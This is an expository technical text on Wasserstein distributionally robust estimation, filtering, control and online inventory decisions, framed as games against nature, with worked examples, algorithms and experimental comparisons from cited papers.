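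In this game, nature has only one best response to the robust estimator when both radii are 0.1. It must multiply every reference value by 1.1 to reach a root mean square of 1.1, and the resulting distribution is still Gaussian. The worst-case distribution for the robust estimator is then also the least favourable distribution. In the support vector machine game, by contrast, nature had many best responses, and some were not equilibrium strategies.

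### Why the equilibrium is Gaussian and affine

The general proof traps the value of the game between two simpler games.

The first game favours nature. The decision-maker may use only affine estimators, whose expected squared error depends on nature's distributions only through their means and covariance matrices. Nature may choose any means and covariances close enough to the reference values, where closeness is the Gelbrich distance

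G² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₂^½ Σ₁ Σ₂^½)^½].

Here μ and Σ are the means and covariance matrices, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Gelbrich distance never exceeds the 2-Wasserstein distance, so nature keeps all its original options and may gain new ones. The value of this game is therefore an upper bound on the original min-max value.

The second game favours the decision-maker, who may use any estimator, while nature may use only Gaussian distributions with the reference means. For a known distribution, the best estimator is the conditional mean of the signal given the observation, which is affine for Gaussians. This game gives a lower bound on the max-min value.

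Both simplified games come down to the same contest between the matrix A and the two covariance matrices. The intercept b can offset any shift of the means that the decision-maker anticipates, so in the first game nature does best to leave the means alone. The objective that remains is

Tr[(I − AH)ᵀ(I − AH)Σₓ] + Tr[AᵀAΣ_w],

where I is the identity matrix. It is convex in A and linear in the covariances. For Gaussians the Gelbrich and Wasserstein distances coincide, so nature faces the same constraints on the covariances in both games, and the matrices it may choose form a convex, compact set. Sion's theorem then makes the upper and lower bounds equal. The min-max and max-min values of the original game lie between them, so they are equal too. The affine estimator from the first game and the Gaussian from the second form an equilibrium, provided the reference noise has an invertible covariance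 matrix.

The Gaussian reference distribution matters mainly for the second bound. Suppose the signal is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise is a standard Gaussian and nature's budget is zero. The best estimator is tanh(y), which stays between −1 and 1, whereas the best affine estimator is y/2. With such a reference distribution, the upper bound can lie strictly above the lower bound, and the affine estimator is only a conservative approximation.

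Nguyen and colleagues extend the theorem to elliptical distributions, which include the heavy-tailed t-distribution, by assuming zero correlation instead of independence. The robust estimator depends only on the reference means and covariances, so it is the same whether the tails are heavy or light. Nature's strategy has the same shape as its reference distribution.

### Computing nature's covariances

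With nature restricted to Gaussians, its problem is to maximise the error left after the decision-maker's best reply,

f(Σₓ, Σ_w) = Tr[Σₓ − ΣₓHᵀ(HΣₓHᵀ + Σ_w)⁻¹HΣₓ],

over the allowed covariance matrices. This function is concave. A solution also yields the robust estimator, through A = ΣₓHᵀ(HΣₓHᵀ + Σ_w)⁻¹, so a single computation gives both players' strategies.

One can rewrite the problem as a semidefinite program, which has a linear objective and requires certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. General-purpose solvers handle such programs, but the matrices grow quickly with the dimension. If the signal and the noise each have 100 dimensions, nature's program contains five symmetric matrices with a total of 25,250 free entries. At 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 2.5 million.

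Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the Frank–Wolfe method, a gradient method for maximising a concave function over a convex set. At each step it finds the point in the set that maximises the function's linear approximation at the current point, then moves part of the way there. The new point is a weighted average of two points in the set, so it stays in the set without correction.

In this game each step has a simple meaning. The gradient of f with respect to Σₓ is (I − AH)ᵀ(I − AH), and with respect to Σ_w it is AᵀA, where A is the best estimator against nature's current covariances. These matrices are exactly the weights on the two covariances in the expected error. Maximising the linear approximation is therefore the same as finding nature's best response to A among Gaussians with the reference means. One iteration runs as follows:

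1. Compute the best estimator for the current covariances.
2. Compute the covariances of nature's best response to that estimator.
3. Move the current covariances part of the way towards them.

The second step has a nearly closed-form solution. If D is the gradient and γ is the penalty on transport, nature moves each reference point x̂ to γ(γI − D)⁻¹x̂, which stretches the distribution most in the directions where the estimator errs most. A bisection search finds the γ at which this stretch uses the whole budget. In the one-dimensional example with radii of 0.1, the first full step raises both standard deviations from 1 to 1.1, and no further steps are needed.

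With the standard step size of 2/(t + 2) at iteration t, starting from t = 0, the distance from the optimal value shrinks like 1/t. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version that adapts the step size to the local curvature of f, and prove that its distance from the optimal value shrinks by at least a constant factor at every iteration. The proof uses the curved boundary of the feasible set and a gradient that never vanishes on it. It also requires positive radii and invertible reference covariances. If the signal's reference covariance is singular, only the 1/t rate is guaranteed.

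The guaranteed improvement can be very small, at most about 2% per iteration in the one-dimensional example. In practice, the adaptive Frank–Wolfe method did much better, finding highly accurate solutions in 20 iterations at 1,000 dimensions. The commercial solver MOSEK, on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, ran out of memory on every semidefinite program above 100 dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues describe the Frank–Wolfe method as orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose solvers.

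### Filtering and control

The Kalman filter repeats this kind of estimation over time to track the hidden state of a linear system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the next state from the current estimate, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) replaces the correction with the robust estimator from a game against nature. The prediction for the next step then uses the covariance that nature chose.

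In their game, unlike the one above, a single Wasserstein ball surrounds the joint distribution of signal and measurement, so nature can correlate the noise with the signal. In a two-dimensional example, nature makes them negatively correlated, so that the noise partly cancels the signal. As the radius grows, the covariance between signal and measurement falls towards zero, and the robust estimator tends to ignore the measurement altogether.

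The choice of distance also matters. Earlier robust filters measured nature's changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the one-step game with this divergence, the optimal estimator is the ordinary one for the reference distribution, whatever the radius, and nature inflates only the variance of the signal. The radius changes the filter only because the inflated variance enters later predictions.

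Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared the filters over 500 simulated runs of a standard test system with two hidden states, one measurement and one uncertain coefficient. When the coefficient varied over a small range between runs but stayed constant during each run, both robust filters beat the classical one. When it changed at every step within that range, all three performed about equally. Over a range ten times as large, the Wasserstein filter did significantly better than the classical filter and somewhat better than the Kullback–Leibler filter. The comparison favors both robust filters, because the researchers reported each one's results at the radius with the lowest long-run error.

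Many practical systems are nonlinear. For these, engineers use the extended Kalman filter (EKF), which approximates the system by a linear one at each step. *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (2026) accounts for the approximation error by using a Wasserstein ambiguity set around the noise distribution.

In control, the decision-maker also acts on the system. In the linear-quadratic problem, it chooses inputs to keep a linear system close to a target, with quadratic penalties on both the deviations and the inputs. If the controller observes the state exactly and the noise has mean zero, the best policy does not depend on the noise distribution, so accounting for uncertainty about that distribution changes nothing. When measurements are noisy, the controller has to estimate the state, and the best estimate depends on the noise distribution.

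A first version of this game appeared in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2023), with finitely many periods and mean-zero noise. In *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues also let nature choose the means and allow several ways of measuring its changes to the distribution, including the 2-Wasserstein distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They again find an equilibrium in which nature's distribution is Gaussian and the controller's inputs are affine in its measurements.

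One obstacle is that today's input affects tomorrow's measurement, which affects tomorrow's input. Taşkesen and colleagues remove this loop by simulating the system without noise under the same inputs and subtracting the simulated measurements from the real ones. The differences depend only on the noise. The cost is then convex in the coefficients of the policy, and the same two-sided bound applies.

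Nature leaves the means at zero because the controller could cancel any nonzero mean with a constant input. It uses its budget on noise that is at least as variable in every direction as the reference noise. Taşkesen and colleagues conclude from this that a designer who distrusts the noise model can scale up its covariance and solve the ordinary control problem.

Their Frank–Wolfe algorithm uses a Kalman filter and dynamic programming to solve one ordinary control problem at each iteration. It is guaranteed to converge only at the slower rate, but it ran faster than a semidefinite programming solver on every instance they tested. The robust policy significantly reduced worst-case costs and performed almost as well as the non-robust policy when the reference distribution was correct.

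### Older games against nature

Abraham Wald framed statistics as this kind of game in the 1940s. In his theory, nature picks the unknown state of the world, and a statistician picks the decision rule that minimises the largest expected loss over the possible states. Wald showed that, under suitable conditions, this rule is also the best response to a least favourable prior, a probability distribution over the states. Here the affine estimator is such a rule, and nature's Gaussian is the least favourable prior.

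In Peter Huber's 1964 work on robust estimation, nature can replace a fixed fraction of Gaussian errors with errors from any symmetric distribution. The least favourable resulting distribution is Gaussian in the middle with heavier, exponential tails, and the matching estimator limits the influence of extreme observations. The affine estimator guarantees a low average squared error against every distribution in the ball, including those with rare large errors, but a single extreme measurement can still move its estimate by any amount. Huber's game would therefore better suit a user who worries more about faulty sensors than about misjudged variances.

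### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics of Wald's approach object that it prepares for a nature more hostile than the real one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that many regard the classical minimax estimator, which guards against every distribution on a given set, as "overly pessimistic". Limiting nature to a Wasserstein ball around a reference distribution reduces this pessimism. At radius zero the decision-maker fully trusts the reference distribution, and larger radii give nature more distributions to choose from.

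In the example where only the signal can vary, the robust gain of 0.69 limits the worst-case error to 0.692, compared with 0.8125 for the ordinary gain of 0.5. But even with a modest ball, the robust gain does worse if the reference distribution is right, with an error of 0.574 instead of 0.5. This gap widens if the signal varies less than expected.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret as an alternative in 1951. Regret is the difference between the decision-maker's loss and the smallest loss available to someone who knows nature's distribution. Minimax regret selects the decision whose largest regret is smallest. The table shows minimax regret applied to linear estimators when the signal is Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 1.5, and the noise has standard deviation 1.

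| Estimator | Error if s = 0.5 | Error if s = 1 | Error if s = 1.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gain for each s | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.692 | 0 |
| Reference gain, 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.500 | 0.813 | 0.120 |
| Minimax-regret gain, 0.504 | 0.315 | 0.500 | 0.808 | 0.115 |
| Robust gain, 0.692 | 0.503 | 0.574 | 0.692 | 0.303 |

Minimax regret hardly changes the reference estimator here, because it accounts for the harm from trusting the observation too little as well as too much. The worst-case criterion depends only on the error at s = 1.5, where every estimator does badly. Someone who must keep the error below 0.7 still needs the robust gain, since neither of the other two fixed gains meets that limit.

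Regret also makes the game harder to solve. For a fixed decision, the expected loss is linear in nature's distribution and the smallest achievable loss is concave, so their difference is convex. Nature therefore does best at the extremes and has to randomise between them. In the example, it chooses s = 1.5 with probability about 0.38 and s = 0.5 otherwise. A mixture of two different Gaussians is not Gaussian, so a decision-maker free to use any estimator would no longer choose an affine one.

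The case for regret is strongest when nature controls how informative the data are. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, consider a decision-maker who uses signals of unknown precision to judge which of two equally likely states is true. Under the worst-case criterion, nature would make the signals worthless and the decision-maker would ignore them. Under minimax regret with a single signal, nature chooses a worthless signal or a perfect one with equal probability, and the decision-maker assigns probability ¾ to the state the signal indicates.

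A decision-maker who minimizes maximum regret remains cautious even in large samples. As the number of signals n grows, nature mixes worthless signals with slightly informative ones, whose precision approaches that of a worthless signal at the rate 1/√n, so some regret remains even with unlimited data. If the true precision is fixed and better than chance, the decision-maker eventually learns the state, but Che and colleagues show that the error shrinks only like e^(−C√n) for some constant C. If the decision-maker knew the precision, the error would shrink exponentially in n.

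Whether worst-case estimation is too pessimistic in practice depends largely on the radii. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 50-dimensional signals and noise, estimating each reference covariance from 100 samples and averaging over 100 simulations. The ordinary estimator had a regret of 16.7. Guarding only against errors in the signal distribution reduced it to 13.2, guarding only against errors in the noise distribution reduced it to 6.0, and guarding against both reduced it to 2.2. Using a single ball, without requiring the signal and noise to be independent, reduced it only to 13.1.

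Each of these figures is for the best radius or pair of radii, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true distributions. A user who sees only y cannot tune the radii by checking past estimates against the signal, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the radii as statements of prior belief.

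## Ordering stock from a stream of data: reaching the equilibrium value by gradient steps

In the cases so far, the decision-maker had all the data before the game began. A shop that restocks every day sees demand one day at a time, and solving a new convex program after each observation is slow. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) ask whether one gradient step per observation is enough to reach the robust decision. They test this on a version of the newsvendor problem that Scarf studied in 1958.

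The shop chooses an order θ between 0 and 1 before it learns a demand index z, also between 0 and 1. Demand is z², the order costs θ + θ², and each unit sold brings in 4. The loss is the negative of the profit:

ℓ(θ, z) = θ + θ² − 4 min(θ, z²) = max{θ² − 3θ, θ + θ² − 4z²}.

The first piece applies when the shop sells out and the second when stock is left over. Both are convex in θ and concave in z, as in the programs for the support vector machine. Nature can shift the demand indices by an average squared distance of at most 0.01, so it can lower every index by 0.1 or lower a few of them by more.

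### One observation by hand

Suppose the only observation is z = 0.8, which means a demand of 0.64. A shop that trusts this figure orders 0.64 and earns a profit of 1.510. If nature moves all the probability to z = 0.7, the profit falls to 0.910.

If the order θ is at most 0.56, nature does better to concentrate its budget. It lowers the index by (0.64 − θ)/0.8 with probability 0.0064/(0.64 − θ)² and otherwise leaves it at 0.8. The robust order is about 0.525. Nature then cuts demand to 0.43 with a probability of about 0.49, and the expected profit is 1.117. If the data are right and the index is always 0.8, the robust order earns 1.300, and the guarantee costs the shop 0.210.

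Chen and colleagues' algorithm does not compute this order directly. It repeats three steps:

1. An oracle, a subroutine that solves nature's problem, returns a distribution Qₜ whose expected loss against the current decision θₜ is within δ of the worst case.
2. The decision-maker computes a subgradient gₜ of L(θ, Qₜ) at θₜ, moves to θₜ − ηₜgₜ, and projects the result back onto Θ if it falls outside.
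3. The algorithm updates the running average of the decisions, which is its output.

The step size is ηₜ = D/(G√t), where D is the diameter of Θ and G is the steepest slope of the loss in θ. In the inventory problem D = 1 and G = 3, so the step size is 1/(3√t).

With the single observation at 0.8 and a first order of 0.5, the first five orders are 0.5, 0.73, 0.15, 0.65 and 0.27. The orders swing because the early steps are too long. When an order is above 0.56, nature lowers all of the demand and the shop cuts its order sharply, after which nature can gain little by lowering demand. The average of the five orders is 0.46, which is closer to 0.525 than any of the last four orders.

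### Why the averages approach an equilibrium

The section on the support vector machine explained why such averages approach an equilibrium when the ambiguity set is fixed and nature's replies are exact. After T rounds, let θ̄ be the average decision, Q̄ the average of nature's replies, and R_T the regret against the best single decision in hindsight. With exact replies, the gap between the worst-case loss at θ̄ and the lowest possible loss against Q̄ is at most R_T/T. If the oracle's reply in each round falls short of the worst case by up to δ, the average worst-case loss can exceed the average incurred loss by up to δ, and the bound becomes

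max over Q of L(θ̄, Q) − min over θ of L(θ, Q̄) ≤ R_T/T + δ.

The value of the game lies between the two terms on the left. The worst-case loss of θ̄ is therefore within R_T/T + δ of the best possible, and Q̄ is equally close to being least favourable. Neither player can gain more than this amount by deviating from the pair (θ̄, Q̄). An oracle error of δ in every round adds only δ to the final bound, however many rounds are played.

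It remains to show that regret grows more slowly than T. Take any fixed decision θ and see how one step changes the distance to it:

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ‖² − 2ηₜ gₜ·(θₜ − θ) + ηₜ²‖gₜ‖².

This is an inequality because projecting onto Θ can only bring the decision closer to θ. By convexity, gₜ·(θₜ − θ) is at least L(θₜ, Qₜ) − L(θ, Qₜ), the amount by which θₜ did worse than θ in that round. A round in which the decision-maker does much worse than θ therefore moves it towards θ, and this cannot go on forever because the distance is never more than D. Summing over the rounds with the step size above, the distance terms contribute at most GD√T/2 and the terms with ‖gₜ‖² at most GD√T. The average regret is then at most

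R_T/T ≤ 3GD/(2√T),

which is 4.5/√T in the inventory problem.

The bound holds however nature chooses Qₜ, even if nature's options change from round to round, so the decision-maker needs no model of nature's behaviour.

Game theorists knew versions of this argument in the 1950s as unpublished "folk theorems", according to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). In the 1990s Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire used a player with low regret and an opponent who always gives a best response to explain boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Hazan and colleagues, 2014) applies the idea to robust optimisation, where the adversary picks the worst noise instead of a distribution. The number of rounds in its method does not depend on the dimension of the problem.

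### When the data keep arriving

In the online game, the reference distribution P̂ₜ puts equal weight on the first t observations. Nature's reply in round t must lie within the budget of P̂ₜ, so the ambiguity set changes with each observation. Chen and colleagues measure success against a fixed target, the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within the budget of the true distribution P*. Their suboptimality gap is the worst-case loss of θ̄ minus this target.

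The budget stays the same as the data grow because it protects against a future that differs from the past, and more data about the past do not remove that risk. An earlier analysis of online DRO, which Chen and colleagues cite, required the budget to shrink to zero.

The same regret bound applies. The new difficulty is that nature responds within an ambiguity set centred at P̂ₜ, while the gap is defined using the set centred at P*. In the duality formula from the first section, moving the centre changes only the distribution over which the c-transform is averaged. For losses made of concave pieces, Chen and colleagues show that the c-transform is no steeper in z than the pieces at the relevant values of λ. The worst-case loss therefore changes by at most a typical slope of the loss times the Wasserstein distance between the two centres.

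Their main theorem bounds the gap, with probability at least 1 − τ, by the sum of four terms:

- the average regret, at most 3GD/(2√T)
- a constant times the average Wasserstein distance between P̂ₜ and P* over the rounds
- a constant times √(log(2T/τ)/T), which is needed because the decisions depend on the same random observations as P̂ₜ
- the oracle error δ.

The theorem assumes independent observations from P*. If the transport cost is a power p > 1 of the distance, the theorem also requires P* to have light tails, which bounded demand guarantees. None of the constants depends on the budget. The constant in the second term depends on how the loss varies with z at the robust decision, so a much steeper loss at other decisions does not weaken that term.

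If the oracle is accurate enough, the bound simplifies to

gap ≤ C (log(T/τ)/T)^min{1/m, 1/(2p)},

where m is the number of coordinates of z and C does not depend on T. The result excludes the borderline case p = m/2. In the inventory problem m = 1 and p = 2, so the exponent is ¼. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. With ten coordinates the exponent is 1/10 and halving takes about 1,000 times as much, and with twenty coordinates about a million times as much.

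This slowdown comes from the second term, because a sample covers a high-dimensional space slowly. The regret bound does not involve m. A decision-maker who solved the full problem after every observation would still rely on P̂ₜ, and Chen and colleagues describe their rate as consistent with known results for that offline approach.

The oracle needs only modest accuracy. The corollary sets δ to (log(T/τ)/T)^min{p/m, 1/2}, which is about 0.035 in the inventory problem with 10,000 observations and τ = 0.05.

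### Simulated demand

In the first experiment the demand index takes the values 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95 with probabilities 0.1, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05. Because the true distribution is known, the duality formula gives the exact solution of the game. The table compares the robust order with the ordinary one, which maximises expected profit under the true distribution.

| Order | Expected profit under the true distribution | Worst-case expected profit |
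|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 0.423 | 0.725 | 0.403 |
| Robust: 0.317 | 0.634 | 0.457 |

At the equilibrium, nature lowers the demand index by about a quarter in the two weakest cases and in 69% of the middle case. It leaves strong demand unchanged because a shop that orders 0.317 would still sell out after a small cut and lose nothing.

Chen and colleagues generated 200 streams of 10,000 observations each and started every run at an order of 0.5. The mean gap of the online robust method fell from 0.026 after 10 observations to 5.54 × 10⁻⁶ after 10,000. This was only slightly larger than the gap of an offline method that re-solved the robust problem on all the data up to that point.

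The guarantee is far weaker than this result, since the regret bound alone is 0.045 after 10,000 rounds, about 8,000 times the observed gap of 5.54 × 10⁻⁶. The bound covers every convex loss with slopes up to 3, including losses with sharp corners. Here the worst-case loss is smooth near its minimum and exceeds that minimum by about 15(θ − 0.317)², so the observed gap corresponds to an order about 0.0006 away from the robust one. The θ² in the loss also helps, because with this kind of curvature, suitable step sizes can keep regret to the order of log T instead of √T.

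The experiments also included two non-robust methods, one online and one offline, which minimise the average loss over past demand. Their gaps did not vanish, because the ordinary order has a worst-case profit 0.054 below the best possible (see the table), however much data the shop collects. These methods are designed for a different problem, and if the true distribution never changes, their order earns 0.091 more on average.

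The online robust method took 0.0225 seconds to process a stream of 10,000 observations, compared with 0.5865 seconds for the repeated offline robust solutions. The online and offline non-robust methods took 0.00368 and 0.00774 seconds, respectively. These times are medians over five runs on one stream. They are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on larger problems, because demand here is a single number with only five possible values, which makes nature's problem very small.

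### Bike rentals

The second experiment uses the number of bikes rented each day in 2012, from a public dataset. Chen and colleagues divided the daily count by 10,000 to get the demand index and kept the same costs and revenue. They trained both online methods on the 274 days from January to September, in calendar order, then evaluated the methods' orders on the 92 days from October to December.

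| Method | Mean profit, October–December | Worst-case expected profit around those months |
|---|---|---|
| Online, robust | 0.485 | 0.309 |
| Online, non-robust | 0.497 | 0.194 |

The robust order's worst-case profit was 59.3% higher and its mean profit about 2% lower. Earlier in the stream, the difference in mean profit was larger, at one point 18.4%. From the thirteenth day onwards, the robust method always had the higher worst-case profit.

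This is a better trade-off than in the simulation, where robustness reduced expected profit by 13%. One possible reason is that neither order was fitted to the last three months, so the non-robust order was not necessarily the most profitable in those months.

However, the improvement is in a calculated worst case, and the calculation uses the same budget as the robust method. Demand changed between the two periods, or at least could have, and the non-robust order earned slightly more on the days that followed. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because daily rentals in calendar order are not independent draws from one distribution. The experiment does show that the algorithm still runs sensibly on one such stream, with one choice of budget.

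### The work left to the oracle

The decision-maker's side of the algorithm takes little computation because the oracle does the harder work of computing nature's response. In the inventory problem, that response is also easy to compute. At a given penalty rate λ, nature either leaves a demand index z unchanged or shrinks it to λz/(λ + 4), whichever gives the larger loss after subtracting the penalty. A search over λ then finds the rate at which nature uses exactly its budget.

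Other problems need an optimisation solver. As Orabona points out, computing a best response means solving an optimisation problem, so access to gradients is not enough. Letting nature take gradient steps too would be simpler, but Chen and colleagues explain in their earlier paper on oracles that these steps would usually take Q outside the ambiguity set and that projecting it back is often intractable.

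The oracle in that paper, which gives each sample its own share of the budget, relies on a subroutine that finds, for each concave piece of the loss, the worst point within a given transport cost of a sample. The oracle is fast if this subroutine is fast, because the rest of the work grows only with powers of the logarithm of the required accuracy.

In tests on a laptop, the oracle's values matched those of the commercial solver MOSEK to a relative error of about 10⁻⁵. The two took similar times on problems of moderate size. With 500 samples in 500 dimensions, MOSEK ran out of memory and Gurobi exceeded a ten-minute limit, while the oracle finished.

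A long stream can also make each round slow, because the oracle's running time is proportional to the number of distinct samples. If every observation is different, the oracle processes t samples in round t, or about 50 million over 10,000 rounds. If demand can take only five values, the total is at most 50,000. A method by Wang and Stellato, which Chen and colleagues cite, compresses the stream by grouping similar observations into clusters.

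### What happens to nature's strategy

The online algorithm keeps the average of the decisions but discards nature's replies. The average is enough for a shop that only needs to know how much to order, but inspecting the least favourable distribution requires Q̄ or a substitute for it.

Nature's best response to the final decision is often not the least favourable distribution, as in the support vector machine example, but in the inventory problem it is, because an equilibrium exists and nature has only one best response to the robust order.

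The online algorithm could also compute nature's average, Q̄, with one more line, but the meaning of Q̄ would change slightly. Each Qₜ lies within the budget of a different P̂ₜ, so Q̄ lies within the budget of the average of all the P̂ₜ. This average gives more weight to early observations, because they appear in more rounds and share the weight with few others at first. In a stream of 10,000, the first observation counts about ten times as much as it would in an equally weighted sample. The distortion fades as the stream grows, because the average of the P̂ₜ also approaches P*.

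Storage is the other obstacle. In experiments with a fixed set of 100 samples, averaging 40 of nature's replies produced a distribution on 4,040 points. Compression reduced this to 116.5 points on average and slightly narrowed the gap. On the largest problem, solving the game took 160 seconds and compression took another 334. A faster version, which replaces each piece of the loss with its tangent at the final decision, took 0.29 seconds and left a slightly larger gap.

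## Linear predictors with a nonconvex loss

In the inventory and support vector machine problems, the loss was the largest of a few concave pieces, and this let a solver or an oracle compute nature's response. The squared error in regression and the error rate in classification lack this structure. Shafiee and colleagues show that nature's problem remains manageable for these losses because they depend on the data only through one number, the score θ·z:

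ℓ(θ, z) = L(θ·z).

L is a function of one variable that need not be convex or concave. In linear regression, the score is the prediction error θ·x − y (the outcome y enters with a fixed weight of −1), and L(s) = s². In linear classification, the score is yθ·x, and L might equal 1 for s ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. In phase retrieval, a sensor records the size y of a linear measurement but not its sign, and one possible loss is L(s) = ||s| − y|, which has minima at s = y and s = −y.

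Moving a unit of probability from ẑ to z costs ‖z − ẑ‖ᵖ for some norm and some p ≥ 1, and z can be any vector.

### From many dimensions to one

For a given penalty weight λ, nature maximises L(θ·z) − λ‖z − ẑ‖ᵖ over all z. With 784 features, a grid over z with ten values per feature would have 10⁷⁸⁴ points.

Write the new point as z = ẑ + Δ, so that the score changes by θ·Δ. A move of length t changes the score by at most t‖θ‖∗, by the definition of the dual norm, and some direction v of length 1 achieves this maximum. The cheapest way to produce any given change in the score is therefore to move along v or −v. Movement in other directions adds to the cost without adding to the loss, so nature only has to choose a signed distance γ:

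ℓ_c(θ, λ, ẑ) = max over γ of { L(θ·ẑ + γ‖θ‖∗) − λ|γ|ᵖ }.

This is Theorem 3.8(ii) of Shafiee and colleagues. It holds for any norm and any p ≥ 1, and generalises a result by Blanchet and colleagues for squared distances scaled by a matrix. A grid of a thousand values of γ now replaces the impossible grid above. If nature can change the features x but not the label or outcome y, the same argument applies to x alone, and ‖θ‖∗ then involves only the weights on x.

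The theorem requires an unbounded data space. In the digit experiment, pixel brightness is bounded, so nature could not keep moving along v once some pixels reached their limits.

The formula becomes simpler if the price applies to changes in the score instead of distances. Define the envelope of L as

L_p(s, λ) = max over s′ of { L(s′) − λ|s′ − s|ᵖ }.

If L is upper semicontinuous and grows no faster than |s|ᵖ, the worst-case loss equals

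min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε‖θ‖∗ᵖ + average of L_p(θ·Ẑ, λ) under P̂ }.

The envelope never lies below L, and it approaches L as λ grows. For p = 1 it is the Pasch–Hausdorff envelope, the lowest function above L whose slope never exceeds λ. For p = 2 it is the Moreau envelope. Textbooks usually define both with a minimum, which amounts to working with −L.

The Pasch–Hausdorff envelope explains why robustness so often reduces to a penalty on the weights. Suppose the steepest slope of L is K, and L grows at the rate K far from zero. The envelope is then L if λ ≥ K and infinite if λ < K, so the best λ is K, and the worst-case loss is the average training loss plus εK‖θ‖∗. The penalty in the support vector machine is the case K = 1, but the result does not require L to be convex.

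The phase retrieval loss ||s| − y| meets this condition with K = 1. For a single measurement with x = 1 and y = 1, and a budget of 0.2 that nature can spend only on moving x, the worst-case loss is

||θ| − 1| + 0.2|θ|.

It equals 1 at θ = 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.2 at both θ = 1 and θ = −1. Nature's problem no longer appears in the formula, but the decision-maker still has to minimize a nonconvex function.

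This game still has an equilibrium. Nature moves 0.1 of the probability from x = 1 to x = 0 and another 0.1 to x = 2. The lowest expected loss under this distribution is 0.2, which both θ = 1 and θ = −1 achieve.

### Gradients from nature's best move

To run gradient descent on θ and λ, one needs the derivatives of the c-transform, which is itself the result of a maximisation. The envelope theorem supplies them. At the best distance γ*, small changes in γ have no first-order effect on the maximum, so one can hold γ* fixed and differentiate the rest. For p = 2, the derivatives of λε + ℓ_c(θ, λ, ẑ) are

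- ε − (γ*)² with respect to λ
- L′(θ·z*) z* with respect to θ, where z* = ẑ + γ*v is the point to which nature moves ẑ.

The derivative in θ is the gradient of the loss at nature's point z*. A stochastic gradient step therefore draws one data point, finds nature's best move z*, and updates θ as if z* were the observation. It also raises λ if the squared distance exceeds the budget and lowers λ if it is below the budget. The reference distribution can be continuous, as long as one can sample from it.

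These formulas assume that γ* is unique and that L has a derivative at the new score. If L is convex, a tie between several values of γ* matters little, because each value gives a subgradient. An approximate search for γ* gives approximate gradients. Shafiee and colleagues point to methods that tolerate such errors when L is convex.

### When the search has a single peak

A one-dimensional search is easier still if its objective is concave, because bisection then finds the maximum quickly. For p = 2 this happens, as in the squared-error example, once the transport cost curves more than the loss. If the curvature of L is at most M, it is enough that

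λ > M‖θ‖∗²/2.

Whether the best λ is that large depends on the budget. Let A be the root mean square of the slopes L′(θ·Ẑ) over the data. For a differentiable convex L, Shafiee and colleagues prove that some optimal λ lies between

A‖θ‖∗/(2√ε) and A‖θ‖∗/√ε + M‖θ‖∗²/2.

A small budget ε therefore makes the best λ large. At the best λ, the search has a concave objective for every allowed θ if ε < a/(RM)², where a is the smallest value of A² and R is the largest value of ‖θ‖∗ over Θ.

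The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)) has M = ¼. With a single sample at yx = 1 and θ between −2 and 2, its slope is smallest in magnitude at θ = 2, where the magnitude is about 0.119. Then a is about 0.0142, and the condition holds for budgets below 0.057. If some allowed θ makes the slope zero at every data point, then a = 0 and no positive budget satisfies the condition.

Blanchet and colleagues show that, under further conditions on L and the data and for small enough budgets, the objective is strongly convex in θ and a rescaled λ near its minimum, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some parabola. Stochastic gradient descent then takes on the order of 1/ζ steps to come within ζ of the optimum, and the computation for each one-dimensional search grows only like log(1/ζ). The corresponding non-robust problem may lack this curvature and take on the order of 1/ζ² steps.

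### Squared loss

For L(s) = s² and p = 2, nature maximises s′² − λ(s′ − s)². If λ < 1, it gains without limit by moving farther. If λ > 1, the maximum is at s′ = λs/(λ − 1), and the Moreau envelope is λs²/(λ − 1). Write r for the root mean square of the scores and N for ‖θ‖∗. The worst-case loss is then

min over λ > 1 of { λεN² + λr²/(λ − 1) }.

With μ = λ − 1, the expression in braces becomes

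εN² + r² + μεN² + r²/μ.

The product of the last two terms does not depend on μ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at μ = r/(√ε N). The sum is then 2√ε N r, and the worst-case loss is

(r + √ε N)², with λ = 1 + r/(√ε N).

For r = 1, N = 1 and ε = 0.04, the optimal λ is 6 and the worst-case loss is 0.24 + 1.20 = 1.44, or (1 + 0.2)². The preprint by Shafiee and colleagues prints the fraction in λ upside down. That would give λ = 1.2, where the expression to minimise equals 6.048. This value also lies outside the preprint's own bounds, which are 5 and 11 in this example.

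At λ = 6 nature multiplies every score by 1.2, so a data point with twice the prediction error moves twice as far. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, describe how this pattern changes with the exponent p when nature can alter x but not y. If the i-th prediction error is rᵢ and nature moves that point by a distance tᵢ, the worst-case loss is

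max over t ≥ 0 of (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖θ‖∗)², where the average of tᵢᵖ is at most δᵖ.

Here δ is the Wasserstein radius, which equals √ε for p = 2. As p tends to infinity, every point moves by δ, and the problem becomes ordinary adversarial training for linear regression. For p < 2 the worst-case loss is infinite unless θ = 0, because squared error grows faster than the transport cost.

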